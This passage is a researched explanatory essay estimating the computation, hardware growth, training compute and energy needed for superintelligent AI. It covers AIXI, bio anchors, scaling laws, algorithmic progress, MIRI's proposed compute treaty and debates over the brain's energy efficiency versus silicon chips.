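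Letting a language model think for longer is a form of search too. The operator can allow it a longer chain of reasoning or have it make many attempts and pick one. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam with one attempt at each, 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and 93% when another program chose the best of 1,000. Later that year OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

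In the ARC-AGI case, using 172 times as much computation halved the failure rate. Whether that justifies the extra computation depends on the task, because halving the failures on a puzzle test has little value, while a single success on an important research problem could be extremely valuable. If 300,000 agents each needed 172 times as much computation to work at an expert's level, they would use as much computing power as about 52 million ordinary agents. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run that many ordinary agents with prompts of 25,000 tokens but not with prompts of 128,000.

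Making many attempts also works only if there is a way to recognise the right one. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because a computer can check a formal proof. Genewein and colleagues note that OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch in 2026, many in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Checking a business strategy or a theory of ageing may take years, and a thousand answers may be no more useful than ten.

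### AIXI, the theoretical upper limit

Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, takes search to its limit by treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how its surroundings work and reward it. It initially gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simple explanations start out far more probable than complicated ones. After each observation, it drops the programs that predicted something else, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs. It needs no separate rule for when to explore, because it tries something new whenever the information is likely to bring more reward later.

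The corresponding measure of intelligence, which Hutter developed with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the same weights:

score = the sum over all computable tasks of 2^(−K) × the agent's average reward on the task

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. AIXI's top score is an average across tasks, so a specialised program can beat it at a particular one.

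AIXI is incomputable because some programs never finish and no general method can identify all of them. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed time. The work for each decision is roughly that time multiplied by 2^length. There are about 10^30 possible 100-bit programs, each about as long as 13 typed characters. If testing each one took a single operation, the 300,000 H100s of the middle estimate would need about 130 years to make one decision. A thousand times as many chips could test programs only ten bits longer in the same time.

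Better approximations consider only a family of hypotheses that a computer can average over quickly, but Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as still far from a practical recipe. They see a language model trained to predict vast amounts of text as, in a loose sense, a limited version of AIXI's predictor, which could perhaps become a general agent with enough planning added. This is a reason to think that current methods could produce much more capable systems, but it doesn't tell us how much hardware those systems would need.

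### How fast hardware is growing

The world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Sales growth has slowed since a surge in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You, October 2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports a 4.6-fold yearly rise in the capacity to run agents, comparing all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with the total a year earlier. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of Li's analysis, gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The calculation assumes agents that already have 262,000 tokens in memory and read about 1,000 new ones with each request. In a check with the model Kimi K3, real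 chips delivered only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. Moving from the H200, an H100 with more memory, to the best Blackwell chip multiplied capacity per chip by eight, while the move to Rubin should multiply it by only about 2.2.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the performance of the largest single machines grew about 2.5-fold per year from 2019 to early 2025. About half of this growth came from using more chips and half from using faster ones. New Carlisle, at three and a half times the size of Colossus, is roughly as large as the leading machine would be by the middle of 2026 on that trend. If the trend continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion, and do 2×10^22 FLOP/s, equivalent to 20 million H100s. It would use 9 gigawatts, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial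 site uses. Pilz and colleagues think electricity supply is the constraint most likely to break the trend, although companies could spread the work over several sites.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that what they call effective compute, which counts better software as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round down. At that rate, the world would have about 10,000 times as much effective compute in 2030 as in 2026. They warn that each factor is uncertain.

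In one set of simulations, Burtsev considers much slower growth. He assumes, for illustration, that an ASI needs 100 times as much computation as an AGI and that computing capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 per year, or about 28% annually. A hundredfold increase then takes ln 100 ÷ 0.25, or about 18 years.

How much this wait delays ASI depends on how much hardware is available when the software for AGI arrives. If there is eight times as much as AGI needs, capacity has to grow only another 12.5-fold, which takes about ten years. Hardware then causes no delay in Burtsev's scenario, where the software takes almost 12 years to get from AGI to ASI. If there is only twice as much as AGI needs, the hardware takes nearly 16 years and delays ASI by about four. If there is only three-quarters as much, AGI itself is delayed by about a year.

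All these waits are much shorter at the growth rates that researchers have actually measured:

| Growth rate | Factor per year | Years to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Burtsev's illustration | 1.28 | 18 |
| Largest AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 | 5 |
| All AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Capacity to run agents, 2025 to 2026 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Effective compute, including better algorithms | 10 | 2 |

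If a brain-equivalent is 10^15 FLOP/s, the largest data centre already has enough arithmetic speed for 300,000 of them. If it is 10^17, the site would need 43 times its current speed to run that many. The largest site would reach that speed in about four years at 2.5-fold growth per year, or in about 15 years at Burtsev's rate.

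## How much computation it would take to train one

One large data centre might have the arithmetic speed to run 300,000 brain-equivalents, but someone would first have to train the model. With today's methods, training a model takes far more computation than any single use of it. Estimates for training a human-level system range from about 10^22 FLOP to roughly 20 orders of magnitude more.

### Why training costs more than running

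For each token it writes, a language model does about two operations per weight. To learn from a token during training it does about six, because the computer also has to work out how each weight contributed to the error. Training is therefore only about three times as expensive per token. The total is so large because of the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion of them:

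6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 6×10^24 FLOP

With that much computation, the finished model could write 45 trillion tokens. A single copy writing 50 tokens per second would need about 28,000 years to write that many.

Developers do many other training runs to find out which designs and data work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The figures below count only final runs, so creating a model may take about ten times as much.

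### From one lifetime to the whole of evolution

A person who is nearly 32 has lived for about 10^9 seconds. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range, growing up and learning a profession takes

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. A thousand H100s at peak speed would do this much computation in under 12 days. At the ends of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP.

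This calculation leaves out the computation evolution used to design the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, accounted for it in a 2020 report known as Biological Anchors, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with the algorithms of that year. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor*, she used six frameworks based on biology, one of which adds up the computation done by all animals throughout evolution. In principle, a developer who had no idea how to design a mind could repeat evolution's search with that much computation.

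Cotra's central estimate for evolution was about 10^41 FLOP. It assumes roughly 10^21 animals alive at any time, nearly all of them nematodes (tiny worms), each doing about 10^4 FLOP/s over something like 10^16 seconds. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives a higher figure of 10^45. Both are far out of reach, since the New Carlisle data centre would need more than four trillion years to do 10^41 operations.

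Several of the estimates in between assume a network about as large as the brain, trained by methods like today's. These estimates increase with the time the network must work on a task before its performance is scored. An hour-long attempt takes 3,600 times as much computation as a one-second attempt, and Cotra made separate estimates for tasks lasting seconds, weeks and years. She weighted each framework and combined the results with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms. This gave a median date in the early 2050s.

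### How today's models compare

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | A lifetime, if the brain does 10^13 FLOP/s |
| about 10^23 | GPT-3, 2020 |
| 10^24 | A lifetime, if the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s |
| 6×10^24 | Llama 3 70B, 2024 |
| 10^25 | A level that about 30 models had passed by 2025 |
| 10^26 | A lifetime, if the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s |
| 2×10^27 | 100 days on all of New Carlisle, at a third of peak speed |
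| about 10^41 | Evolution |

The count of 30 models comes from MIRI's *Summary* of a proposed treaty, which names GPT-4 as the first of them. Figures for 2026 are scarce because developers seldom publish them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less. The New Carlisle row is a rough upper limit for a single site, and no developer is known to have used a site to that limit.

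Since GPT-4, developers have therefore trained models with more than the middle lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP, and none of those models is an ASI. This is good evidence that 10^24 FLOP is too little for the methods used so far. It is much weaker evidence against the lifetime estimate, which assumes a learning method as good as the brain's and a starting design as good as a newborn's. The estimate may also be too low. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, most of the 2026 Claude models had less than one lifetime of training. Even a correct lifetime figure would apply to AGI rather than ASI, because a 32-year-old isn't superintelligent.

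### Criticism of the anchors, and how they fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that averaging guesses about a process nobody understood could not produce a useful number. He also expected researchers to find a new kind of method that would make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* extends the first objection, arguing that averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the method behind the estimates is no longer grounded in reality. Its example is the evolution estimate. Nematodes account for over 90% of that estimate, yet how much computation worms did has no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent.

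*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* disputes some readers' view that the evolution figure is a safe upper limit, because the figure counts only the computation in the animals' brains. Someone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in, which could take far more computing resources than storing text for a language model to read. Holden Karnofsky defended the approach on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that even the high estimates would probably become affordable this century, so the exact requirement matters less than it seems.

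Astral Codex Ten judged that Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithms. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient per year, based mostly on one study of image classifiers, and warned that she had spent the least time on this part. The measured rate for language models was about 200%. With all three factors combined, she and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold per year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version in 2025, its predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

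That correction changed only the growth rates. The FLOP requirement itself remains untested, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that its plausible middle value could be luck, with the very high and very low estimates cancelling out. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. She now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote in 2026 that the AI developer Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

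### Scaling laws

Developers have a more direct way to predict what extra training will buy. They measure a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. A loss of 0.9 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 41% (e^−0.9). In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, roughly as

loss = k × (training compute)^(−0.05)

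where k is a constant that depends on the data and the type of network. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which brings it to 0.89, and a hundred times as much brings it to 0.79. Halving it takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times.

The formula can't be used to calculate how much compute an ASI needs, because nobody knows what loss an ASI would have. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports that fluent conversation appeared at about 0.99 on the company's own test, useful step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76. It adds that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which level. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a cruder conversion that doesn't involve loss. It estimates that ten times the effective compute improves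 a model by about one standard deviation of human ability, based partly on how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 on exams. On that scale, going from an average person to the best in a thousand takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute, but human exam scores don't provide such a scale for an ASI.

Scaling laws also hold only while the algorithms and the data stay the same, and both have been improving quickly.

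### How fast the requirement is falling

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that matching GPT-2's loss took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, or about 2.5 times less each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a fall of about 3.5-fold per year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. In a contest described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers cut the training time of a small model on fixed hardware from 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain in about two years.

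Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold per year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. The range is wide because developers keep their training compute secret, which leaves few models to compare. One method fits a line through the models that reached a given score with the least compute, and it can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 240-million-fold improvement over a year.

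According to the same article, most of this progress probably doesn't come from new algorithms. Better training data probably accounts for much of it, and another part comes from designs that help only in large training runs. In experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, a modern Transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though that is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. If this is right, the training requirement would fall more slowly without growth in the size of training runs.

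In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year since then, seven times as fast. With the exponent of 0.05 from 2020, OpenAI's effective compute would have gone from growing less than twofold per year to about fiftyfold. The conversion is rough because that exponent came from ordinary text, not code.

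Several ordinary causes could explain the jump. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the work. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research at once, which would make the jump a one-time catch-up rather than a new permanent rate. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens in 2024, which may have made earlier progress look slower than it was.

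Loss also doesn't reflect a growing part of training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the computer strengthens whatever led to success. This doesn't lower the loss, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on the index of abilities that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 137, between the two.

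### Whether experiments would hold AI research back

If AI systems took over AI research, they might find better algorithms so quickly that the computation needed for training fell sharply without any new chips. But testing ideas also requires chips, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. They examined how strongly OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to compute between 2014 and 2024 when compute became cheaper relative to wages. Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, but if it is below 1, adding researchers without adding chips soon stops helping.

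When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could largely replace chips. They then counted instead how many experiments each company could afford at close to the size of its largest model. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew quickly, and the elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case, a runaway improvement in software could happen only if each discovery made the next one easier, even for a fixed number of human researchers. They think this is implausible.

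The data aren't enough to show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, and the companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and that number is what the second version is about.

Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the 2025 findings inconclusive and ask AI companies to publish the missing figures. The group estimates the strength of the whole feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces better models. For progress to keep accelerating with no extra chips or staff, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since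 coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising.

Epoch AI adds a second possible bottleneck, the compute needed for the final training run. If the best ideas work only in large runs, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would find fewer of them. The article leans towards strong bottlenecks and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year at about 15%, though it allows that progress from better data might not be limited in this way. Other models leave the question open. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) excludes shortages of compute for experiments and training.

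The most direct evidence comes from METR's 2026 study of Anthropic, which, by thezvi's account, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, with no sign of a bottleneck so far. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check that finding. A twofold speed-up is also too small to show what would happen if AI did all the research.

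### Guessing the minimum for a treaty

Anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence by limiting computation has to guess the least that could produce it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) made such a guess for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them into monitored facilities.

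The ban's limit matches the middle lifetime estimate, but MIRI's stated reasons for it concern existing models. MIRI didn't consider the leading models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, but it set the limit far below them because nobody knows how close models are to becoming dangerous. Some models just behind the leaders, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP, were only a little above the limit. In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right response is to brake. It would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. MIRI calls the ban a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train an ASI with the algorithms and data available when the treaty begins.

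Sixteen H100s running at peak speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that inspectors might notice, but only about a week to reach 10^22. MIRI admits that clusters this small are probably impossible to monitor reliably. One reader objected that the limits are too strict, since they are far below the thresholds in existing law, which start at 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's law.

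Another reader thought an ASI could be trained with 10^20 FLOP, which is about 28 hours on one H100 or two weeks on an RTX 4090. No limit on chip clusters could prevent training on that scale. The reader gave no argument for the figure, which is a ten-thousandth of the middle lifetime estimate and would require a learning method far more efficient than the brain's. Nobody can rule out such a method, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

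Even ordinary algorithmic progress would weaken the treaty's limits. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years after its proposal. If algorithms improved threefold per year for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 9×10^24 FLOP did at the start. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold per year, it would match a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 used.

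## Energy use, and the argument that silicon chips fall short

If matching one brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a data centre that matched 300,000 people would draw about 450 megawatts, while their brains use about 6 megawatts. Some researchers conclude from gaps like this that silicon chips can't support a superintelligence. Others think chips will match the brain's energy efficiency but won't go far past it, because the brain is close to the limit for any practical computer. Both claims depend on how much energy an operation uses now and how little it could use.

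### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases a bit. A memory cell that holds a bit can be in one of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. Physicists measure the number of possible states by entropy, which is k times the natural logarithm of that number, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin. The cell's entropy therefore falls from k ln 2 to zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. To do that at temperature T, they must absorb heat equal to T times the gain. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this gives

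least heat = kT ln 2 = 1.38×10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9×10^-21 joules

One joule is therefore enough to erase at most about 3.5×10^20 bits. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that this limit applies to a computer that reuses its memory. A computer with an endless supply of blank memory could record new information while giving off almost no heat, since it would never have to erase anything. But the memory has to be blanked beforehand, and the limit applies when that step is included.

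An H100 uses 7×10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation, enough to erase 240 million bits at the Landauer limit. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the 10^14 spikes that reach its synapses each second (the middle of Carlsmith's range) gives 2×10^-13 joules per spike, enough to erase about 70 million bits. The brain figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it attributes all the brain's energy use, including upkeep, to synapses.

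A spike at a synapse may be equivalent to anywhere from one to 100 FLOP, so a fairer comparison uses the brain's total computation. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, it is 35 times as efficient as an H100. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it is 3,500 times as efficient. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the H100 is more efficient, because it could do the same computation on 7 watts.

### Where a chip's energy goes

Most of a chip's energy goes into moving numbers around. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected rough published figures for each step. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors.) Their figures for moving data are per bit, which the table converts to a 16-bit number:

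| Step | Energy, in trillionths of a joule |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 |
| Moving a 16-bit number across the chip | about 10 |
| Sending a 16-bit number to another chip | 16 to 160 |
| Reading a 16-bit number from memory | about 80 |

Reading a number from memory takes about 500 times as much energy as multiplying it. A model with 70 gigabytes of weights needs about 2.8 joules to read them all once and about 0.02 joules for the arithmetic on one token. Using each read to serve many users therefore saves energy as well as time.

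At full speed, by these figures, an H100 uses about 150 of its 700 watts for arithmetic and 130 for reading memory. The remaining 400 or so cover data movement within the chip, control circuits and other overheads. Wires accounted for about half of processors' switching energy in 2004, and their share has probably grown. Shrinking a transistor cuts its switching energy, but a millimetre of wire holds about as much charge as it did in 2007, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire.

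Idle transistors also leak current. If the 80 billion transistors in an H100 were the older, flat kind, leakage would use about 520 watts, roughly three-quarters of the chip's total power use. Manufacturers switched to fin-shaped transistors in the 2010s, which cut the leakage to about a hundredth of a watt.

### How much room ordinary transistors have left

To find out how far the technology could go, Ho and colleagues added up the two costs that they could not eliminate:

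energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + energy to charge the wires

The energy needed to charge the wires is their capacitance per metre multiplied by their average length, their number and the square of the voltage. Because the voltage is squared, lowering it is the most powerful way to save energy. Ho and colleagues chose a plausible range for each quantity. The voltage, for example, could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1. They assumed that an operation on 4-bit numbers requires transistors to switch between 30 and 3,000 times in total, since a simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors and perhaps a tenth of them switch at a time.

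Repeated random draws from these ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The energy needed for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9×10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is large, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. Part of the gain would come from reducing overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation completed per clock tick, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 5,000. Even if only a third of the chip serves that kind of arithmetic, that third has about ten times as many transistors as the multipliers need.

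The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, a gain of 29% per year. From 1946 to 2000, the energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years. At the current rate, chips would achieve the remaining 200-fold improvement in about 21 years and reach their limit around 2043. The estimate doesn't cover designs that depart from ordinary chips, such as those that compute inside the memory, signal with light or avoid erasing bits.

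### Stiefel and Coggan's argument

The best-known argument that energy rules out superintelligence comes from Stiefel and Coggan's *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023). They assume that a machine can equal human intelligence only by doing computations as complex as the brain's, at the same rate, and they rule out any shortcut through very clever code. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's chemistry, but they think networks of highly simplified neurons will never be enough.

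Stiefel and Coggan then estimate how much less efficient silicon is than the brain, using the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate ten million neurons. Scaling up to the 10^11 neurons of a human brain gives 2.7 gigawatts, against 12 watts for a real brain. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real time, taking more than eight hours to cover one second. Multiplying the two gaps, they conclude that the brain is 2.7×10^13 times as efficient as silicon.

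Finally, they require the machine to outdo all eight billion people together by a factor of three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Their formula is

power = power of one brain × inefficiency of silicon × number of people × margin

12 watts × 2.7×10^13 × 8×10^9 × 3 ≈ 7.8×10^24 watts

That is about a fiftieth of the Sun's total output. A machine that had to outdo only one person would need 9.7×10^14 watts, still 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2×10^8, not the printed 9×10^8, but correcting this error only divides the results by four.

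The comparison with Blue Brain weakens the argument far more. The project was trying to reproduce the brain's biology, and the resources needed for that are a poor guide to the resources needed for thinking. Its computer ran at about 1.5×10^15 FLOP/s for eight hours to simulate one second of activity in ten million neurons. At that rate, simulating a whole human brain in real time would take about 4×10^23 FLOP/s, four million times the top of Carlsmith's range. That is also about 60 times the most the brain could perform on its power supply if each operation erased at least one bit.

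Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a machine that skipped the biological detail might be 1,000 times as efficient as the simulation, but argue that this would reduce the problem without solving it. By their own formula, however, such a machine would need about 970 gigawatts to be three times as capable as one person, or about 240 gigawatts with the error corrected. Both figures are below American generating capacity.

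Their premise that nothing simpler than the brain will do rests mainly on a list of processes inside neurons, such as changes in the shape of proteins and in which genes are active. Carlsmith's reply would be that these processes matter only as far as they change the signals that a cell sends. If his range is right, the power needed can be worked out from real data centres, which draw about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, cooling included. The table keeps the threefold margin:

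| People to outdo threefold | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 watts | 4.5 kilowatts | 450 kilowatts |
| 300,000 | 14 megawatts | 1.4 gigawatts | 140 gigawatts |
| 8 billion | 360 gigawatts | 36,000 gigawatts | 3.6 million gigawatts |

The United States can generate about 1,200 gigawatts, and the New Carlisle data centre already uses 1.1 gigawatts. Energy is therefore no obstacle to outperforming one person, and at the middle figure, outperforming 300,000 people would take only slightly more power than New Carlisle uses. Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion holds only in the bottom row, where the middle figure is 30 times US generating capacity. Even then, the 200-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues think possible would reduce the requirement to about 180 gigawatts.

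The bottom row is also an odd standard for superintelligence. Eight billion people include infants, and hardly any of the rest are working on the same problem. Stiefel and Coggan themselves say that ten people working together don't produce ten times the thought of one.

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) repeat the 2023 estimate in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, which they adapted from a paper they had sent to the US government. They use Blue Brain, which has since closed, as the benchmark. They now describe the result as the energy needed for "mimicking the human brain", a narrower and more defensible claim than one about superintelligence. They also concede that nobody may know how efficient the brain is until someone defines a biological counterpart of the FLOP.

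Their main concern in 2026 is the electricity and water that AI data centres consume, and they propose borrowing from biology to reduce it. They argue, among other things, that energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons in chips that multiply full grids of numbers, but only in proportion to that number in the sparsely connected brain. This inefficiency is real and a good reason to work on brain-like chips, but it is far smaller than a factor of 10^13.

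### Cannell's claim that the brain is near the limit

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell is more optimistic about silicon. He thinks a human-level system would take about 1,000 graphics chips, but he estimates that those chips could run about 1,000 minds at once on roughly a kilowatt each. He rates the brain even more highly, claiming that it makes close to the best possible compromise between size, speed and energy for a computer that runs on about 10 watts and erases bits as it goes.

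Much of the case rests on wiring. Cannell pictures a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit from the one before. On his account, every copy costs about as much as erasing a bit reliably, which he puts at up to 10^-19 joules, or some 35 times the Landauer limit. A bit that travels one millimetre then costs 10^-13 joules, close to what the wires on real chips use. The brain contains about 10^9 metres of fibres, and he assumes that they carry about 10 bits per second:

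10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt

He adds as much as one more watt for the synapses, because he thinks each one has to multiply a signal by a stored weight with up to about 8 bits of precision. Each multiplication takes about 100,000 particles if it is done with a noisy physical quantity, such as a flow of charged particles. If the minimum is 1 to 2 watts and the brain uses 10 to 20, the brain's energy use could fall by only about a factor of ten.

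In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The two disagree mostly about what a synapse does. If it does little more than pass on a single bit, it wastes nearly all its energy, but if it does a fairly precise multiplication, much of that energy use is unavoidable.

### The physicists' objections

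Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found Cannell's analysis persuasive but could not check it, and in 2023 he offered a prize for scrutinising it in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which drew over a hundred comments. One critic pointed out that a single spike releases about 10,000 molecules at a synapse and lets thousands of ions into the next cell, and that the cells must then pump all of them back. The critic found it incredible that this could be anywhere near the least energy possible. Cannell answered that precision requires many particles. The critic replied that he had not shown why thinking needs that precision.

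Another commenter argued that Cannell had confused the work of simulating a synapse with the work the synapse does, a mistake that Carlsmith's hurricane example warns against.

Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, focused on the wires. His earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, noted that a nerve fibre spends energy all along its length just to move a bit. Moving a bit erases nothing, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for it. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023) extended the point to chips. Byrnes rejected the picture of a wire as a row of copying tiles, because on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long the voltage rises almost everywhere at once, so no part has to copy from another.

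Byrnes attributed the energy use of real wires to a mismatch in voltage. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chip designers use 500 for both because it is simpler. Since energy goes up with the square of the voltage, the wires use something like a million times more energy than they need to. Closing the gap would take a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes listed several candidates, some of which have worked in the laboratory, but he doubted that any would reach commercial chips soon.

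A commenter called spxtr offered an ordinary coaxial cable as a counterexample. By spxtr's calculation, it loses about 0.05×10^-15 joules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the 10×10^-15 that Cannell had treated as the minimum for wires at low voltage. Cannell replied that he regretted the word "fundamental". He had meant a practical trade-off, in which a thick cable saves energy but takes up space that chips and brains don't have. He still thought it significant that engineering and evolution had used entirely different materials to produce wires with similar energy use at similar sizes.

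*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes a separate step, in which Cannell adds extra energy for reliability. A computer may need a lot of energy to hold a bit steady against noise, but in principle it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit.
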